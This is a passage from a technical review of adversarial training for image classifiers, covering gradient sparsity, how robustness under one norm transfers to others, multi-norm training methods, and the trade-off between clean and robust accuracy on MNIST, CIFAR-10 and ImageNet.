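Even when there is only one Bayes classifier, a positive radius ε can shift the boundary. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, for sharp classifiers of any shape, this shift is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the Bayes boundary is regular with respect to the attack's norm, as certain polygons are for the L-infinity norm. So if the data determine the boundary, a small L-infinity attack can move it only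 slightly towards the axes. But the factor in the second bound grows in proportion to the input dimension d, so that bound may be very loose for an image with thousands of pixel values.

The limiting theorem is therefore a poor explanation of sparsity in networks trained with cross-entropy. The first-order penalty is a better candidate because it acts at a positive radius and on a finite training set, which many functions can fit. The proof covers only two-layer networks, but this gives little reason to expect deep networks to behave differently, because the penalty does not depend on the number of layers. The ResNet results support this reading.

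An L1 penalty is less certain to produce zeros in a network than in the Lasso. In the Lasso, each coefficient is a separate parameter, and the kink in its absolute value can hold it at zero. Each coordinate of a network's gradient is a sum over many paths through the layers and changes from image to image, so training cannot simply set it to zero. Lunk and colleagues found that very few gradient coordinates of a ResNet-50 trained at 1/255 were exactly zero, although most were very close to it. An L1 penalty on the gradient seems to concentrate it on fewer pixels without removing any pixel completely.

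Some of the predicted sparsity would occur under any norm. The penalty sums the unsquared gradient norms across images, so a steep slope at a few images is no worse than a gentle slope at many. The network can have almost no gradient at most images and a large one near the boundary, and an L2 limit allows this too. Only the L1 norm favours using few pixels within a single image, which is what per-image Hoyer sparsity measures.

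### Direct gradient penalties

If the L1 norm makes gradients sparse, adding it directly to the loss should have the same effect. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, tried this by training VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either the L1 norm of the loss gradient or its squared L2 norm. The L1 networks tended to be more robust to FGSM at a radius of 2/255, but their gradients were not significantly sparser. Ross suggested that sparsity in the pixels may not be fully achievable, or even desirable, for complex images.

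Gong and colleagues also found that adding gradient norms to the loss did not produce clean saliency maps, while adversarial training of the same kind of network did. They attributed the failure to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. They judged how clean the maps were by looking at a few of them, and did not report a Gini index for the direct penalty.

Poor optimisation could plausibly explain both results. VGG-16 uses ReLU units, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a direct L1 penalty worked badly on a ReLU network but well on networks with smooth activations. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it never differentiates the input gradient. But the L1 penalty gave more robustness than the L2 penalty in Ross's experiment, so it cannot have failed completely there.

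The penalty may also have been too weak. In the ResNet experiments of Lunk and colleagues, sparsity grew with the radius, and Ross attacked the networks at only a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. A third possibility is that adversarial training makes gradients sparse through its effect elsewhere in the ball, which a penalty on the gradient at the centre does not capture. The L1 norm would then be only part of the explanation.

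Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured a nearly constant ratio of L1 to L2 norms, and it held for PGD training too. A constant ratio means constant Hoyer sparsity, which agrees with Ross but not with the rise that Lunk and colleagues measured in ResNet-18. The networks and the training strengths differed, and either difference could explain the conflict.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would train the same network, with smooth activations, separately under an L1 gradient penalty, an L2 gradient penalty, L-infinity adversarial training and L2 adversarial training, then compare the Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients at equal robust accuracy. If both the L1 penalty and L-infinity training gave sparser gradients than their L2 counterparts, the earlier failures would look like problems of optimisation or strength. If only L-infinity training did, the cause would have to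 lie at points in the L-infinity ball away from the clean input.

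## Whether training under one norm protects under another

L-infinity training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, but an attacker might instead change a few pixels completely. There are two views on how much the training helps against such an attack. One is that the norm hardly matters, because adversarial training shrinks the input gradient of the loss, and a gradient that shrinks in one norm tends to shrink in the others, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for L1 and L2 penalties. The other is that training under each norm produces a different defence, which may fail against attacks under other norms.

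To first order, an attack raises the loss by its radius times the dual norm of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, this increase is (8/255)‖g‖₁ for an L-infinity attack, 0.5‖g‖₂ for L2 and 12‖g‖_∞ for L1. Suppose training has reduced ‖g‖₁ to 1, and the gradient has equal magnitude at k pixel values and is zero at the rest. The three attacks then raise the loss by 8/255, 0.5/√k and 12/k, respectively.

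| Pixel values that share the gradient (k) | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 382 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.120 |

If the gradient is spread over the whole image, a network that withstands the L-infinity attack should easily withstand the other two, as the first view predicts. If the gradient is concentrated in fewer than about 382 values, the L1 attack does the most damage.

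Early experiments seemed to favour the first view. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, trained MNIST networks under all three norms and tested them on adversarial examples made for an undefended network. Accuracy was 34% after L1 training, 77% after L2 training and 80% after L-infinity training. But this is a weak test, because examples made for another network do not exploit the weaknesses of the network under attack.

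### Thresholding filters on MNIST

The clearest case for the second view is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The network was small enough for them to inspect its weights, and they found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. A second network, trained from a different random start, developed the same structure.

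A filter with one weight responds to one pixel at a time. With its bias and the ReLU that follows, it computes

ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel value. The output is zero until x exceeds the threshold β/α. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for the three filters of one network. The first two have a threshold of 0.3, with α equal to 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of 0.7, with α equal to 0.86. On MNIST, where the background is 0 and ink is 1, they respond as follows.

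| Pixel | Value | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ink, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Ink | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Background, raised by 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

An L-infinity attack of 0.3 can raise every background pixel without producing a response in these filters. It can weaken the response to ink, but two of the filters still separate ink from background. The protection ends just above the training radius. At 0.35, each background pixel adds 0.07 to the second filter's output, and a digit has hundreds of background pixels. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply just above 0.3.

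The filters give no protection against an attacker who may change a few pixels by up to 1. A background pixel raised to 1 produces the same output as real ink. An L1 radius of 10 allows ten such pixels, and an L2 radius of 2 allows four, since √4 = 2. The L-infinity attacker cannot create any false ink, even though it can change all 784 pixels, with a total L1 length of up to 235.

Thresholds are only part of the defence. The robust networks also had sparser weights in the second layer and very uneven class biases in the last. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks made it misclassify every test image.

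Simple thresholding can provide substantial robustness on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Its accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 was 64%, compared with 88% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 0% for an undefended one. Much of the robustness available on MNIST therefore seems to come from its nearly black-and-white pixels, which photographs do not have.

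### Apparent robustness to L2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with L2 PGD. Its accuracy remained quite good even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes to the images were large enough to confuse people. This looked like strong evidence that L-infinity training protects against L2 attacks too.

Schott and colleagues attacked the same network with a wider range of methods. One was the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class and no gradients. It found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 1.4, whereas the earlier PGD results had implied a median above 5. Turning two pixels from black to white changes an image by about 1.4. The undefended network's median was 1.1 under the best of all the L2 attacks, so L-infinity training had added very little L2 robustness.

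L-infinity training made the network more vulnerable to attacks that change as few pixels as possible. The median attack had to change nine pixels to fool the undefended network but only four to fool the L-infinity network. When attacks could change up to 12 pixels, accuracy was 19% for the undefended network and 0% for the L-infinity network.

Tramèr and Boneh attribute PGD's failure to find these examples to gradient masking, in which damaging changes exist but the gradient does not point to them. The filters' output is flat below the threshold, so a background pixel has almost no gradient. Pushing certain background pixels past 0.3 would change the prediction, but the gradient doesn't show L2 PGD which ones. L-infinity PGD at 0.3 avoids the problem because none of its allowed changes takes a background pixel past the threshold.

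Networks were trained under each norm, then attacked with gradient-based and gradient-free methods. The perturbation radii were 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the combined columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried in that norm.

| Training | L2: PGD | L2: boundary attack | L2: combined | L1: gradient attack | L1: pointwise attack | L1: combined |
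|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| L-infinity | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| L2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| L1 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |

The L-infinity network looks more robust than the network trained on L2 attacks when tested only with L2 PGD, but less robust when tested with the boundary attack. The pointwise attack, which adds black and white specks and then removes as many as it can, is also far more effective against the L-infinity network than against an undefended one.

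The L2 network could have lowered its training loss by learning thresholds, but training happened to reach a different solution that resists real attacks. L1 training protects well against L2 attacks, and L2 training protects well against L1 attacks. Neither helps against L-infinity attacks, where both networks scored below 1%.

### Why defences can conflict

For a linear classifier, weights that resist L-infinity attacks well tend to resist L1 attacks poorly, and vice versa. An attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights w, which is ‖w‖₁ for an L-infinity attack and ‖w‖_∞ for an L1 attack. Among weight vectors of L2 length one, a vector with a single non-zero weight has the smallest L1 norm, 1, but also the largest L-infinity norm, 1. A vector with d weights of equal size has the smallest L-infinity norm, 1/√d, but the largest L1 norm, √d.

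Tramèr and Boneh prove a stronger result, for any classifier, on artificial two-class data. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has many weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a small average that has the same sign as the label. With 10,000 weak features averaging ±0.02, their mean has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

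An L-infinity change of 0.04 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average, but not the sign of the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but it shifts the mean across the weak features by at most 0.0002. A classifier can therefore resist the L-infinity attack by using the strong feature, or the L1 attack by using the weak ones.

No classifier can resist both the L-infinity and the L1 attack. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. Any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

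The proof depends on radii that are just large enough to reverse each kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the distributions it uses are much simpler than real data, so the theorem shows that a conflict is possible but not how severe it is for photographs.

A related conflict appears on MNIST without adversarial training. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that models each class of digits separately and picks the class whose model best fits the image. It kept 80% accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.5 but only 8% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. A version that first rounded each pixel to 0 or 1 kept 39% at the same L2 radius and 77% at the same L-infinity radius.

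### What each norm gives the others on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 under each norm, at the usual radii. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Training | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) | Union (%) |
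|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

L-infinity training transfers well to L2 attacks, where its accuracy is only nine points below that of L2 training. On MNIST it transfers poorly, with 11.3% accuracy under L2 attacks compared with 71.8% for L2 training. L-infinity training gives almost no protection against L1 attacks. Transfer is better in the other direction, with L1 training reaching 22.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

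These figures depend on the radii. Tramèr and Boneh used 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. Their L1 network scored 53.4% under L-infinity attacks, and their L-infinity network scored 16.4% under L1 attacks. The asymmetry had the same direction, but the L1 network looked much better. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the L2 radius moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in a ranking. They recommend comparing accuracy over a range of radii. They also warn that current benchmarks do not cover sparse attacks, so a high place in an L-infinity ranking is little evidence that a network resists them.

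### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to include every norm in training. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this:

- The "max" method runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- The "average" method trains on all three attacked images.
- Multi steepest descent, from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, builds a single attack. At each step it tries an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 move, clips or projects each into its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.
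- Extreme-norm training, from Croce and Hein, uses only L-infinity and L1 attacks, one norm per batch.

On MNIST, gradient masking undermined the max and average methods. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained with them learned thresholds again and reached union accuracies of 52.4% and 49.9%, respectively. Maini and colleagues reached 58.4% with multi steepest descent, and their network had fewer thresholding filters. However, giving up thresholds lowered its accuracy under L-infinity attacks to 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for a network trained on those attacks alone.

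The drop is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein trained their residual network from scratch with each method. The first row shows the best results from separate networks, each trained for one norm.

| Training | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each norm | – | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | – |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
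| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Extreme-norm | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

Compared with the networks trained separately for each norm, the max method loses 2.4 points under L-infinity attacks, 2.7 under L2 and 10.9 under L1. If the separate networks are the best that training can achieve in each norm, union accuracy could be at most 48.1%, and the max method comes within about four points of that. One network can therefore learn to resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks fairly well, so the L-infinity network's 6.3% under L1 attacks was mostly a result of never training on them. Robustness in one norm does conflict with robustness in another on CIFAR-10, but far less than in the theorem's worst case.

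Maini and colleagues had reported a higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10, 47.0%, for multi steepest descent, but they used a slightly smaller L-infinity radius, 0.03, and older L1 attacks. L1 attacks at the time were weak for both training and testing. Maini and colleagues' network trained only on L1 attacks had 7.9% accuracy under L1 attack, while Croce and Hein's had 59.5% at the same radius.

Extreme-norm training relies on a geometrical argument. If a linear classifier gives the same answer throughout an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball, it also gives that answer at every point on a line between them. These points fill the convex hull of the two balls, which contains a larger L2 ball than the balls themselves do. When the L1 radius is much larger than the L-infinity radius, the largest L2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about

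√(ε₁ · ε_∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61.

Without the points between them, the two balls contain an L2 ball of radius only 0.22. The usual L2 radius of 0.5 lies between this figure and the one with those points included, so a linear classifier robust on both balls would also be robust to L2 attacks of that size without training on them. This prediction holds well for deep networks, even though they are not linear. The extreme-norm network never trained on L2 attacks, but its accuracy against them was 66.4%, close to the 68.7% from L2 training. Croce and Hein also varied the two radii while keeping their product constant, and robustness to L2 attacks barely changed.

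Larger networks reach higher robust accuracy. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a wide residual network, which others had trained on L-infinity attacks with extra data, for three epochs using extreme-norm training. Accuracy under L1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by 11.3 points.

*S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports state-of-the-art union accuracy for CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. One set has an L2 radius of 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that the convex-hull argument covers, so training on the extreme norms alone would probably not be enough at that radius. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) presents a method for improving transfer without training on other norms,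 and reports a 2.7% gain under L1 attacks on CIFAR-10.

Some newer figures are not comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) combines L-infinity and L2 training and lists a "union" score of 55.7% for a ResNet-18. This is the average of the model's accuracies under the two attacks, 46.2% and 65.1%, not the share of images classified correctly under both, which cannot exceed 46.2%. The test also leaves out L1, the norm to which L-infinity training transfers worst.

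*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends the problem to 18 attacks that make semantic changes to the image. Giving the norm-based attacks more weight in training improved robustness to them but reduced the emphasis on the others. The paper leaves rigorous benchmarks or a new theory of such trade-offs to future work.

### Gradient size and learned defences

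The first view is right about the size of the gradient. L-infinity training also shrinks the gradient's L2 norm, which helps to explain the good transfer between L-infinity and L2 on CIFAR-10. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not train under an L1 limit and tested only small attacks.

The shape of the gradient is less predictable. Lunk and colleagues found that a larger L-infinity radius made gradients sparser in ResNet-18, while L2 training did not. In principle, sparser gradients leave a network more exposed to L1 attacks. But in two-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients they measured were only as sparse as if about 2,000 pixel values shared the gradient equally, and the L1 attack becomes stronger than the L-infinity attack only below about 382. Unless a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, the first-order formula wrongly predicts that an L-infinity-trained network resists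 L1 attacks better than L-infinity ones.

A more likely explanation is that the linear approximation fails. An L1 attack can move a single pixel value across its entire range, while L-infinity training at 8/255 moves each value by at most eight steps out of 255. The gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of how the network responds to the larger change, and training has not constrained that response. The MNIST thresholds are an extreme example, because the gradient is almost zero at the image and the network responds only after the pixel has moved by 0.3.

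L-infinity training can remove most of a network's protection against L1 attacks while leaving its protection against L2 attacks intact. Croce and Hein took a network trained on L1 attacks and fine-tuned it with three epochs of L-infinity training. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks rose from 22.0% to 44.2%, but accuracy under L1 attacks fell from 60.3% to 25.4%. Accuracy under L2 attacks rose slightly, from 64.8% to 66.6%.

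L-infinity training apparently builds features that are useful in other norms, even when the network is not yet robust in them. Three epochs of L1 training raised the large L-infinity network's accuracy under L1 attacks from 8.1% to 70.2%, the best result at the time. Extreme-norm fine-tuning of an ordinary network did not give competitive robustness.

How much protection transfers also depends on the architecture. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet networks adversarially trained under the L-infinity norm at radius 4/255. The two scored similarly under L-infinity attacks, with 36.7% for the residual network and 35.6% for the vision transformer. Under L2 attacks of radius 2, however, the residual network scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%.

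## Effects on accuracy for unperturbed images

At the usual perturbation radii, L-infinity adversarial training nearly always lowers accuracy on unmodified photographs, so it usually does not regularise in the sense of reducing test error. However, it lowered the error on MNIST in several early experiments, and some large ImageNet networks become more accurate when trained on a mixture of clean images and images with mild adversarial perturbations.

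### Lower error on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with dropout on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM MNIST images. Test error fell from 0.94% with dropout alone to 0.84%, or from 94 errors to 84 on the 10,000 test images. Chance alone can shift such a count by nine or ten, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

Their second experiment was more convincing. They widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600, and without adversarial training the larger network overfitted slightly, with an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of five runs had an error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Adversarial training thus let the network benefit from extra units that otherwise raised its error, as one would expect if it acts as a regulariser. Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because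 the error on clean ones was nearly flat. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better stopping point. Another method, which combined dropout with pre-training, had already reached 0.79%.

The gain does not seem to depend on using the L-infinity norm. Lyu and colleagues trained a maxout network with an L2 limit of 1 on the perturbations and got an error of 0.78%, compared with the 0.84% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for FGSM. With convolutional maxout networks, the error was 0.45% with dropout alone, 0.41% with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 added, and 0.39% with the L2 limit instead. Lyu and colleagues conclude that L2 is consistently better, but the differences are only six and two test images.

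Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean images even when training includes none, at least at a small radius. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained a network with two layers of 800 ReLU units only on FGSM images at a radius of 0.08, without dropout. The network reached an error of 0.78%, compared with a published 1.40% for ordinary training of a network that size.

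Nøkland's results on CIFAR-10 depended on which of two methods he used to prepare the images. The simpler one subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The other, whitening, also removed the correlations between pixel values.

| Network | Preparation | Ordinary error (%) | FGSM images only (%) | Dropout (%) | FGSM and dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whitening | 62.72 | 55.87 | 55.45 | 52.79 |
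| Fully connected | Simple | 40.57 | 38.87 | 39.51 | 39.00 |
| Convolutional | Whitening | 14.50 | 13.62 | 12.97 | 12.55 |
| Convolutional | Simple | 15.65 | 17.09 | 15.95 | 16.00 |

FGSM training helped the fully connected network with both kinds of image preparation, but it helped the convolutional network only on whitened images. Whitening mixes pixels and amplifies fine detail, so an L-infinity ball around a whitened image allows quite different changes to the original pixels. The convolutional network with simple preparation is closest to current practice, and FGSM training raised its error by 1.4 points, even at a radius of 0.01 on the standardised values.

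### Losses at larger radii

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured how the effect on clean accuracy changes with the radius. They trained networks either on PGD-attacked images alone or on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Radius | Clean accuracy, half attacked (%) | Clean accuracy, all attacked (%) | Robust accuracy, half attacked (%) | Robust accuracy, all attacked (%) |
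|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.43 | 99.36 | 95.29 | 95.05 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.22 | 98.99 | 90.79 | 92.86 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17 | 97.37 | 89.51 | 89.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 37.56 | 41.93 |

On MNIST, clean accuracy rose only at the smallest radius, with at most 12 more digits classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, it fell at every radius, by 2.6 percentage points at 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255 when all the training images were attacked.

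Keeping clean images in the loss recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, splitting the loss equally between clean and adversarial images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On MNIST at 0.3, mixing them recovered nearly all the lost clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The loss of accuracy also varies with the details of training. Mądry and colleagues trained a similar convolutional network on MNIST at the same radius of 0.3, using only attacked images. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, a much smaller loss than Tsipras and colleagues found.

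On ImageNet at 4/255, the cost for a strong modern network is about seven points. The Swin-B transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues scored 84.2% after ordinary training and 77.2% after PGD training. Reznik and colleagues list results for 21 robust classifiers, most of them from a public leaderboard as it stood in February 2025. The highest clean accuracy among them is 79.7%. These are the four that they used to generate their test images:

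| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Each figure comes from the same sample of 1,000 images, so a difference of about one point means little. Across these networks, clean and robust accuracy rise together, because the larger networks tend to do better on both. Better training can also raise robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On the full list, one Swin-B from 2022 has 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% under AutoAttack, while another from 2024 has 77.6% and 57.7%. The trade-off appears when one trains the same network with and without attacks, but the amount of clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness is not fixed.

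*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. For Swin-L in the table, the error under attack is 37.7%, of which 20.3 points are clean error and 17.4 are boundary error. TRADES, introduced in the same paper, lets the user choose how much clean error to accept to reduce boundary error.

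### Predictive but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, because the most accurate classifier may rely on features that a small attack can reverse. They prove this for artificial data with one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p (say 0.95), and d weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same kind of data in their theorem about conflicting norms.

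With d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, the average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the strong feature does. An L-infinity attack of radius 2η ≈ 0.108 reduces this to 0.1% but doesn't change the strong feature's sign.

If we ignore the rare cases in which the weak features' average is wrong without an attack, the two kinds of feature disagree on clean data only when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong class, so they disagree with the strong feature whenever it is right, which is 95% of the time. Suppose a classifier chooses the class on which the features agree, and follows the strong feature in a fraction s of disagreements. Its clean accuracy is 1 − 0.05s and its accuracy under attack is 0.95s, so increasing s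 lowers the first and raises the second.

| Fraction of disagreements in which the classifier follows the strong feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 76 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under an attack of radius 2η or more is at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

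which is 19δ for p = 0.95. More training data cannot help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also prove, for a linear classifier with a standard margin loss and slightly stronger weak features, that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives zero weight to all the weak features, so both accuracies equal p.

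Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels very weakly associated with the label. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.2 gave those pixels none, as expected from the threshold for linear classifiers. An ordinary classifier trained on only the few most strongly associated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker associations raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. The pattern of weights is more useful evidence than the accuracy table for this experiment, which must contain a mistake because it gives the adversarially trained classifier 70.05% on clean test images and 74.65% on attacked ones.

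Tsipras and colleagues attacked deep networks at radii far larger than those used in training, for example 0.25 instead of 0.005 on a subset of ImageNet. The altered images often looked like examples of another class when the network had been adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it had been trained normally. This suggests that the features that networks still use after adversarial training are closer to the ones people use.

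### Objections to this explanation

The theorem shows that a trade-off is possible, but it concerns artificial data that photographs may not resemble. People are a counterexample, since they classify photographs accurately and hardly notice most attacks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features and so lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

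The second reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the loss is inevitable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score about 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, compared with 73.7% for their best network. If that is roughly right, most CIFAR-10 photographs contain enough robust information to identify the class, and networks are failing to use it.

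Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also differs from what the artificial data predict. On the artificial data, a classifier that drops the fragile features is equally accurate with and without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy but only 45.8% under PGD. Giving up fragile features therefore cannot be the full explanation, because the network lost some clean accuracy and remained fragile on nearly half of the images it classified correctly.

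Other explanations attribute more of the accuracy loss to learning. Tsipras and colleagues describe a model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, but a classifier can be both robust and accurate with unlimited data. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the loss to adversarial training's difficulty in learning certain features of the examples. It reports that training labels better designed to guide the network correctly and make its task easier significantly improved both clean and robust accuracy. Such gains would be impossible if networks had already reached a limit set by the data.

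### Separate normalisation for attacked images

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network. The first test used EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. On ImageNet, B3 scored 81.7% after ordinary training and 78.2% after PGD training at 4/255 on attacked images only. When Xie and colleagues switched to clean images after 175 epochs of PGD training, B3 recovered to 81.5% and B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above its 84.5% from ordinary training. The early PGD training evidently did no lasting damage to accuracy, and it may have helped the larger network.

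AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together but gives each group its own batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract the batch average from each channel of a network's activity, divide by the standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If equal numbers of both share one layer, the combined average is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.12. Before the scale and shift, clean activity then averages −0.45 and attacked activity +0.45, so later layers receive two different distributions. Separate layers would centre each group at 0.

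AdvProp gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack each image with PGD while the network uses the auxiliary layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with the auxiliary layers.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

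The auxiliary layers make up about 0.5% of B7's weights and are discarded after training. The default attack takes five steps of 1/255 within a radius of 4/255. For weaker attacks, Xie and colleagues reduced the radius to as little as 1/255, where a single step was enough.

The table compares AdvProp with the simple mixture, in which clean and attacked images share their normalisation layers. Both use the default attack.

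| Network | Ordinary training (%) | Shared normalisation (%) | AdvProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

With separate normalisation, mixing attacked images into training raised clean accuracy for both ResNets instead of lowering it. For EfficientNet-B7, separate normalisation added only 0.1 points, because the mixture already beat ordinary training with shared normalisation. Earlier attempts to mix attacked images into ImageNet training had always lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller radius, 4/255 instead of 16/255, and their stronger networks. Even ResNet-200 lost accuracy with shared normalisation, so a large network is not enough to prevent the loss, and something about the architecture must matter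 too.

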